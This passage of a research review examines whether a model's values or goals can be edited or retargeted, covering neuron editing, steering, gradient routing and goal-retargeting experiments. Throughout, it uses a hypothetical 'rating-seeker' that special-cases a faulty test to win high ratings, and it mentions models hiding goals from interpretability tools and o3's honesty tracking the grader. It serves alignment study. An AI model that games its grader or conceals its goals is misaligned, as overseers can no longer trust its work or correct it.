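The studies closest to editing a preference deal with broad human values, such as achievement or tradition. In *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons linked to each of four groups of values. With their method, ValueLocate, they tell a model to immerse itself in a description of someone who holds a value or its opposite, then ask how it would act in everyday situations. They count a neuron as a value neuron if the share of prompts on which it is active differs by more than 3 percentage points between the two kinds of description. In Llama-3.1-8B, fewer than 0.4% of neurons qualified, most of them in the middle layers.

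Su and colleagues then amplified the neurons that favoured a value and suppressed those that opposed it. Another model rated how strongly the answers expressed the value, from 1 to 5. For openness to change, the rating reached 4.68, compared with 4.42 for the best alternative method of choosing neurons. Changing the same number of random neurons had little effect. Editing more neurons damaged the text. The researchers did not test factual accuracy or reasoning.

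These neurons may have more to do with acting a part than with what the model prefers. The researchers found them through role-play, and even the prompt for ordinary answers told the model to imagine it was a real person. Han and colleagues found that prompted values rely partly on different mechanisms from unprompted ones, which adds to this concern. The rating also measures how much an answer sounds like a value, so it could change even if the model's choices stayed the same.

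Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing*, used a test closer to a choice. Their questions describe a situation in which one action fits a value and another doesn't. They fitted a probe for each of ten values and picked neurons whose output vectors pointed most strongly along the probe's direction or against it. While the model runs, their method, NeVA, changes each chosen neuron's activation m to

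m × (1 + sign(m) × sign(s) × β)

where s is positive if the neuron's output points towards the value and negative if it points away. With β = 0.9, an activation of 2 becomes 3.8 in a supporting neuron and 0.2 in an opposing one. An activation of −1 in an opposing neuron already pushes towards the value, so it grows to −1.9.

On Llama-3-8B, this raised the share of answers that favoured achievement from 6% to 52%. An existing steering method reached 28%. Yang and colleagues also measured what they call value leakage:

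leakage = rise in another value / rise in that value when it is itself the target

If steering towards achievement raises power by 8 points, and steering towards power raises it by 20, the leakage is 0.4. Leakage averaged 0.402 for NeVA and 0.673 for the older method, so even NeVA, the more precise method, raised other values by about two fifths as much as targeting them directly. The measure ignores values that fall, so it understates the side effects. The model's score on a broad knowledge test dropped slightly, from 65.7% to 64.1%.

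NeVA changed which action the model recommended or said it would take, and random neurons had almost no such effect. But the model never had to carry out the action, and a model can say it would work late to win a promotion and still choose the easier of two tasks. Each test also lasted only one turn.

### Attempts to edit judgements

A moral judgement about one kind of action is more like a fact, because it has a subject. In *CounterMoral*, Ripa and Davies (2026) wrote more than 1,200 edits in the style of ROME's benchmark. One changes what cheating on an exam illustrates from "dishonesty" to "creativity". They chose unusual judgements to make the test hard. They applied ROME and other methods to GPT-2 XL, an old model with no assistant training.

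ROME produced the new judgement almost every time on the edited sentence. It did so in 79% of cases when the researchers reworded the verb, but in only 27% when they reworded the action, such as by replacing "cheating" with "committing academic dishonesty". ROME had built its key from the action's original wording, so a new wording matched the key poorly. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a kind of fine-tuning that trains only small matrices added to the model, reached 93% with reworded verbs and 86% with reworded actions.

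Ripa and Davies suggest that moral judgements may be spread more widely through a model than facts are, but the choice of key could explain ROME's result instead. Judgements of similar actions stayed the same under every method, though the researchers consider their test of this too limited to be reassuring. The edits changed the word that completes a sentence, and a model that describes cheating as creative is not necessarily more likely to cheat.

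Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tried to make Llama-3.1-8B score business proposals as individual experts would. Nine experts had scored proposals on qualities such as technical validity and innovativeness. The researchers edited the model with AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME that restricts each weight change to directions meant to preserve existing knowledge. After a few edits, the model's scores matched an expert's exactly 27.9% of the time, up from 17.9%, and the share that were off by two points or more fell from 54.3% to 41.6%.

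Most of that gain came on criteria for which the proposal's text supplied the evidence. Accuracy rose by about 26 points on technical validity but by only 5 on innovativeness and 1 on competitive advantage. Adding the experts' own account of their criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine. Part of the problem may be that the experts' scoring is inconsistent. When they rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of their scores were the same.

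The edit may also have taught the model little more than how high an expert's scores usually are. If an expert tends to score two points lower than the model, lowering every score by two would produce more exact matches without changing how the model judges the proposals. LoRA did better than editing for four experts, in one case by more than 25 points, and editing did better for the other five, by at most 5 points. Lin and colleagues see editing as a lightweight adjustment for experts who already score much as the model does.

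| Study | What changed | Carried over to | Effect on other behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues | How strongly answers express a value | Two other sets of value questions | Text got worse as more neurons changed |
| Yang and colleagues | Which action the model favours in a described situation | New situations, for one turn | Other values rose too; small loss of knowledge |
| Ripa and Davies, with ROME | The word that completes a moral sentence | New verbs, but rarely new descriptions of the action | Almost none in a limited test |
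| Lin and colleagues | Scores for business proposals | New proposals, modestly | Not reported |

None of the four tested whether the change survives further training or showed that it altered what a model chooses to do, so the evidence for premise 5 is weak. Researchers could test the premise more directly with the task choices that Gilg and colleagues used. They could measure the utilities, edit the model to like filing more, and measure again. If the premise holds, filing should gain against every other task, and the choice between geometry and history should stay the same. They could then fine-tune the model on unrelated data and repeat the measurement.

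### Steering during training

Both methods for editing value neurons are forms of steering, though developers could build some such changes into the weights. Multiplying a neuron's activation by 1.2 on every text has the same effect as multiplying its output weights by 1.2. NeVA's rule depends on the sign of the activation, so no equally simple change to the weights would reproduce it.

Further training can undo a weight edit, as it did when Guo and colleagues retrained their models. It can't undo steering, because the extra code adds the direction on every run. But it can make the direction out of date, much as fine-tuning Qwen to be a sadist did to Gilg and colleagues' probe for the default Assistant. Anyone who downloads an open model can also leave out the steering code.

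Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 as a way to use steering to influence what training changes. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the method. An automatic procedure takes a written description of a trait, such as flattery, and finds a vector for it by comparing average activations. Subtracting that vector while the model runs can suppress a trait that fine-tuning introduced.

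A developer can also add the vector during fine-tuning to make the model less likely to learn the preference from the data. Suppose a set of customer-service conversations is full of flattery, and the model would fit the conversations best if its activations were 3 units further along the flattery direction. Ordinary training would change the weights to produce that shift. If extra code adds the 3 units during training, the model already fits that aspect of the data, so training changes the weights little to account for it. The developer removes the code after training, which also removes the flattery it produced.

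The developer has to add the right amount. If the code adds only 2, training can supply the missing 1, which remains afterwards. If it adds 5, training may push the weights 2 the other way, and the finished model could be unusually blunt. The developer must also suspect flattery beforehand and have a direction that produces it, but this doesn't have to be the direction the model normally uses. If adding it makes the flattering answers probable enough, training puts less pressure on the model to develop the trait anywhere, so this use depends less on premise 3 than a weight edit does.

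### Training a concept into a chosen place

Developers could try to decide in advance where a preference will form, rather than search for it in a finished model. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, found that what a model learns depends partly on which layers are trained. They trained LoRA matrices in the early, middle, late or all layers of Llama-3.1-8B. One of their tasks was a behavioural rule that the model had to apply only under a certain condition.

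When researchers trained the late layers, the model applied the rule in 93.1% of the cases that called for it, about as often as when they trained every layer. But it correctly withheld the rule only about 64% of the time, compared with 85.8% when they trained the middle layers. Training the middle layers also led to better withholding in four other model families. Training every layer gave the best overall results on this task, with 94.0% for applying the rule and 89.6% for withholding it. A model must also learn when a preference applies, so training the preference into one narrow place could make the model act on it too often.

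Restricting training to certain layers puts everything the model learns in those layers. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes a way to train different parts of a model on different data. Training normally uses each example's gradient to update weights throughout the model. Gradient routing multiplies the gradient by a mask, usually made of ones and zeros, that depends on the example. The gradient passes through and can change weights where the mask is 1, but stops where it is 0. The mask doesn't change the activations, and the model still uses all its parts to compute its answer.

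A developer could confine rating-seeking to a removable part of the model during training. Examples that reward rating-seeking would update only a reserved block of neurons, and all other examples would update the rest of the model. After training, the developer would delete the block. The developer would not need to search for the preference, because the training procedure would have determined its location.

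For the rating-seeker, it is hard to know which examples to route. When the tests are right, the developer can't tell from an example which goal it will strengthen. If the developer routes all such examples to the reserved block, deleting the block may also remove the model's ability to write the function. If the developer routes only examples with known faulty tests, those with unnoticed faults will still train rating-seeking into the rest of the model.

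## Whether the goal of a planning process can be replaced

If an edit met all four requirements and the rating-seeker stopped chasing ratings, the model would need another goal, and the planning that used to win high ratings would have to work equally well for that goal. This is premise 6, which people have debated since 2022. A few experiments on small game-playing agents are relevant to it.

### Retargeting the search

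In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed that developers "just retarget the search". The proposal rests on two assumptions. One is that the AI has learned an internal concept that matches what its developers want it to pursue, such as what the user intends. The other is that it has developed a general search process, which takes in a goal and returns a plan for reaching it. Developers would then take three steps:

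1. Find the internal concept for the intended goal.
2. Find the search process.
3. Make that concept the goal of the search process.

The rating-seeker's search process might have "a high rating" as its goal. If a developer replaced that goal with "what the user needs", the model would use its knowledge of code to report the faulty date test instead of adding a special case.

Wentworth argued that this would eliminate the inner alignment problem, which is to get a system to pursue the goal its developers chose. The developers would still have to choose a good goal. He expected that they would have to build it from the AI's own concepts, and guessed that "user intention" would be easier to express than "human values". They would probably also have to repeat the retargeting during training, starting when the search process had only partly formed. He did not think the method was robust enough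 for a superintelligence.

*What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022) explained why training might produce a planning process whose goal can be replaced. Planning a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle involves smaller problems, such as reaching Sacramento, and a process that accepts any destination can solve those too. The essay also argued that training favours compact solutions, and that one process for many goals is more compact than a separate procedure for each. In the comments, Ivan Vendrov doubted this because the usual training methods favour small weights rather than short descriptions. He added that applying a process to its own results suits recurrent networks, which run the same weights repeatedly, better than transformers. A language model that writes out its reasoning can partly get round this, since it reads its earlier results back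 in. The essay still made Vendrov substantially more inclined to expect search inside trained networks.

### A new goal with an old heuristic

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that an efficient search may work well for only one goal. The debate used the example of A\*, a standard algorithm for finding routes. For each square it can reach, A\* computes

f = g + h

where g is the number of moves so far and h, the heuristic, is an estimate of the number still needed. It always continues from the square with the lowest f, so h determines where it looks first.

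Take an open grid of 25 squares, with the start in the centre and the goal in the top right corner. Let h be the number of columns plus the number of rows between a square and that corner. A developer now moves the goal to the bottom left corner but leaves h as it was. The values of f are:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 (old goal) |
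| Row 2 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Row 3 | 8 | 6 | 4 (start) | 4 | 4 |
| Row 4 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Row 5 | 12 (new goal) | 10 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

A\* examines the nine squares with a value of 4, then those with values of 6, 8 and 10. It reaches the new goal last, although that goal is only four moves from the start. If it could examine only 15 squares, it would find no route. If h were measured to the new goal and ties went to the square nearest that goal, A\* would examine only five squares.

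Here A\* eventually finds the shortest route, because h never changes by more than 1 per move. Other heuristics can also produce a bad plan. Suppose a two-move route passes through a square where h is 10, while h is 0 at the goal and all along a four-move route. A\* returns the four-move route because it reaches the goal that way with f = 4, before it expands the square on the shorter route, where f = 1 + 10 = 11.

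Wentworth replied that a general search process can generate a heuristic for each new goal. In a maze, for instance, the straight-line distance, which ignores the walls, is a rough guide to the path length between any two points. Such a process would recompute h in the grid as soon as the goal moved. Wentworth also argued that heuristics depend more on the environment than on the goal. For example, someone with little free time benefits from picking a time slot first, whether they are planning a shopping trip or a holiday.

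This reply doesn't fully answer another of Shah's points, that the result may depend mostly on which plans the model proposes. A model that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans, so it chooses from only the plans it comes up with, which might number ten or a million. The rating-seeker might come up with ten ways to pass the faulty date test, none of which involves reporting the fault. If a developer changed only how the model chooses among them, it would still pick a special case, the one that served the user best.

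Another commenter on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* gave the example of the chess program Stockfish. Its methods for judging whether a move is likely to win, and its tables of solved endgames, would be little help if its goal became having as many pawns as possible. The commenter expected a retargeted AI to lose out to more specialised ones for the same reason. Someone replied that a generally intelligent system must be able to handle unfamiliar tasks, and that some inefficiency would be acceptable if developers could retarget all the relevant AIs. That would require every developer to cooperate.

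The rating-seeker is an easier case than Stockfish, because good ratings and good service usually require the same code. Most of its shortcuts would still work after the change. They would fail mainly where the two goals conflict, as in the faulty date test. The developer wanted to fix those cases.

### Whether there is one goal to replace

A system may not have a single place that holds its goal. Shah described two possible designs. In one, the whole system searches for ways to achieve a single fixed goal, and training would probably build in many shortcuts that help only with that goal. In the other, the rest of the system uses search as a tool for one small goal after another, such as finding the failing test and then opening the right file. To change what the second kind of system pursues, a developer would have to change the part that decides which goals to pass to the tool.

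Wentworth had a tool of this kind in mind. He proposed replacing only the outermost goal, so that the process could still work on smaller ones. Shah asked why training wouldn't already have fixed the outermost goal to "reward" if a fixed goal worked so well. He eventually accepted that the design was plausible and saw no very strong reason retargeting would fail on it. But he still expected trained systems to rely mostly on skills specific to their training and only a little on search.

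They also disagreed about whether a person's search process could be retargeted. Shah doubted that this would be easy in an adult, even with full access to the brain. Wentworth thought it was basically possible, since people can take on almost any job, but said that the retargeted person would pursue one target single-mindedly, unlike a normal human. Similarly, an AI model retargeted to "what the user needs" might override habits that used to restrain it, such as refusing dangerous requests.

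Finding the search process may also be hard. *Searching for Search* (2022) says that researchers have very little idea which algorithms to expect in neural networks, and that search algorithms are more varied than the usual examples suggest. A developer who could read the goal but not replace it might still benefit. One commenter on Wentworth's proposal suggested restarting training with different settings whenever the emerging goal was wrong. This would make premise 6 unnecessary, but repeated attempts would also favour models whose goals the tool misreads.

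### Giving a learned concept a high value

In 2023 Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that learns like the brain, set out a related plan. He assumes a system in which one part produces thoughts, including plans, and another gives each thought a value that affects whether the system acts on it. Developers would wait until the system had learned the concept "human flourishing", find the activations that stand for it, and set their value very high. The system's design would already include a place for values, so developers would not have to find one in a trained network.

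Byrnes compares this to a person who comes to adore the moon. That person might collect moon-themed trading cards, volunteer as an astronaut, and oppose anyone planning to blow up the moon. In a simple version of the idea, the value of a thought is a weighted average of the values of its concepts. If "the moon" is worth 10, "poster" is worth 0 and both have equal weight, the thought of a moon poster is worth 5.

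This approach could fail if developers locate the wrong concept. Suppose they look for "human flourishing" by playing the system videos in which people say those words, then give the activations they find a value of 10 and everything else 0. They may have located "someone saying 'human flourishing'" instead. If a plan to cure a disease gives the located concept a weight of 0.6, and a plan to film people saying the phrase gives it 0.9, the cure will score 6 and the film 9, so the system will prefer the film. Byrnes suggests guarding against this by studying when the neurons are active and what they connect to.

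The right concept can also fail when a system pursues it hard. A capable system may consider unusual plans that separate things that normally go together in a flourishing life, such as pleasure and friendship, and the developers would have no control over which it favoured. Setting every other value to zero could also make the system incompetent, because it would assign no value to useful steps such as recharging its battery. Byrnes would let such steps gain value over time, but they might then compete with human flourishing. He calls the plan mediocre and says he doesn't know whether it would lead to a good future.

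In a comment on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Byrnes listed other open problems. One is getting safely through the period before the system has learned the concept. Another is that a system's own intentions may be especially hard to find, because researchers can't trigger them just by showing the system something and seeing which neurons activate. A system that hides its goals would make this harder still. One proposed answer is to run the interpretability tools continuously from the start of training and correct a bad goal before the system can hide it, but this would be very expensive.

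Wentworth has continued to work on the assumption about concepts. In *The Plan* (2025), retargeting the search is still the last step, and the main obstacle is our limited understanding of natural abstractions, which are concepts that very different minds would all form because of how the world works. His example is a box of gas. Collisions soon wipe out almost all information about the molecules except their total energy, their number and the volume of the box, so any observer trying to predict the gas would do well to use those three quantities. How a neural network represents such concepts is, in his words, "much more wide open".

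A commenter replied that love and humour may depend on how the human mind is built, and may not be natural concepts for an AI. The commenter also doubted that an AI given these concepts would extend them to new situations the way people do. A narrower target, such as doing what the user asked, would depend less on concepts like these.

### Moving the cheese

Researchers have tried to redirect small agents by changing their activations. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network with 3.5 million parameters, trained to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the top right part of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and the corner diverged, three distances, including the distance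 from the fork to the cheese, predicted whether the agent would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy. Always predicting that it would reach the cheese gave 71.4% accuracy.

About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels tracked the cheese. Each channel is a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly maps the maze. The researchers replaced the activations in these 11 channels with activations from other mazes. This changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place.

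The researchers could often send the agent towards a chosen square by raising just one of the layer's 32,768 activations. To measure their control, they took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves leading to that square. If three moves have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, for example, the score is the cube root of 0.36, or 0.71. In 13 × 13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they changed one channel and 0.695 when they changed all eleven. Moving the actual cheese worked better, so the network probably also tracked the cheese in ways they hadn't found. They had less control over squares far from the path to the top right corner.

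These edits probably changed the network's representation of where the cheese was and left its tendency to seek cheese unchanged. Subtracting the difference that the cheese made to the activations often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. The agent also had a second goal, the corner, which the researchers could only partly control. Adding a vector for the corner made the agent more likely to go there, but subtracting the vector didn't make the agent less likely to do so. A developer who replaces one goal may therefore leave another in place.

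### Changing a plan and changing its purpose

The maze study doesn't show that its agent planned ahead. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) found planning in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. A bad push can make the puzzle impossible to solve, so planning ahead helps. The agent's designers had not given it an explicit model of how moves change the board.

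The researchers used probes to read which way the agent would next push a box off each square. Together, these readings formed routes that grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. The agent seemed to abandon routes that would not work, and its plans became more accurate when the researchers made it wait five steps before acting.

They then built levels with a short route and a long one, and added the probes' directions to the activations to make the agent take the long one. In the last layer, this worked 98.8% of the time for the agent's own path and 80.6% of the time for a box's path. Random directions of similar size worked 27.8% and 4.1% of the time.

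*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains part of the mechanism in a recurrent network trained on the same game. Some channels store the planned pushes, and the weights between these channels encode how each move changes a position, which lets the network extend a route. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a route and erase its last few steps, so that another route can form. In principle, the same weights could extend a route to a target anywhere on the board, which is the kind of reusable planning that premise 6 requires.

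The interventions by Bush and colleagues changed only the agent's route, and it still pushed the boxes onto the targets. Sokoban gives an agent no other goal to pursue, so it is a poor setting for testing whether a planner can pursue a new one.

*Searching for Goals*, a 2025 write-up inspired by Wentworth's proposal, describes an attempt to find and change the goals of a transformer agent with about 5 million parameters. The agent played Craftax, a game similar to Minecraft in which it gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. Probes on the agent's activations could predict which of several goals it was pursuing, but probes on the raw game state did about as well. Steering the activations along the probes' directions did not make the agent pursue other goals. The comparison between probes is weak evidence that the agent has no internal goals, because the best thing to do next is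 often obvious from the game state.

Changing the weights worked better. The researchers fine-tuned copies of the agent on single goals, such as killing cows or building bridges across water, then moved the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Moving between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, was enough to match the fine-tuned copy. The researchers think this may have strengthened reflexes the agent already had, such as attacking a cow when one is near. The agent seemed to have separate weights for separate goals, with no shared place where a developer could insert a new one. The researchers also found no long-range reasoning they could redirect.

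The method also requires first training an agent on the new goal, because the weights it moves come from that agent. It therefore wouldn't help the rating-seeker's developer, whose problem is that the grader makes mistakes.

### From game-playing agents to language models

Language models may be easier to retarget than these agents, because an agent trained on one game has learned only a few goals, while a language model can work towards almost anything a user describes. *Searching for Goals* similarly suggests that models trained on vast amounts of text may already have learned any goal a developer would want to give them.

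However, a prompt changes the model's task, which may not be its outermost goal. The rating-seeker also accepts whatever task the user sets, because completing tasks earns high ratings. The developer needs to change the model's reason for accepting the task, and none of these experiments looked for that reason in a language model.

The study of OpenAI's o3 resembles the maze experiment in this respect. The model's honesty came to depend on what it believed the grader rewarded. If the model was seeking reward, the researchers had changed its belief about how to get reward without replacing that goal. Its behaviour changed a great deal, but it might change back if the model learned what the grader really rewarded.

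The difference in architecture may matter less than Vendrov's comment suggests. The main Sokoban agent is recurrent, but Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a non-recurrent Sokoban network. They leave open whether agents learn to plan in more general environments.

Steering could change which of two tasks Gemma chose, but the researchers did not test whether Gemma would then plan a long project around a new goal. Researchers could test premise 6 directly by training one model to plan projects as cheaply as possible and another to plan them as quickly as possible, then replacing "cost" with "time" inside the first model and comparing its plans with the second model's. Suppose the quickest plan for a project takes three days, and the quickest of the cheap plans takes eight. If the edited model finds the three-day plan, its planning has adapted to the new goal. If it produces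 the eight-day plan, it is still generating cheap plans and then picking the fastest of them.
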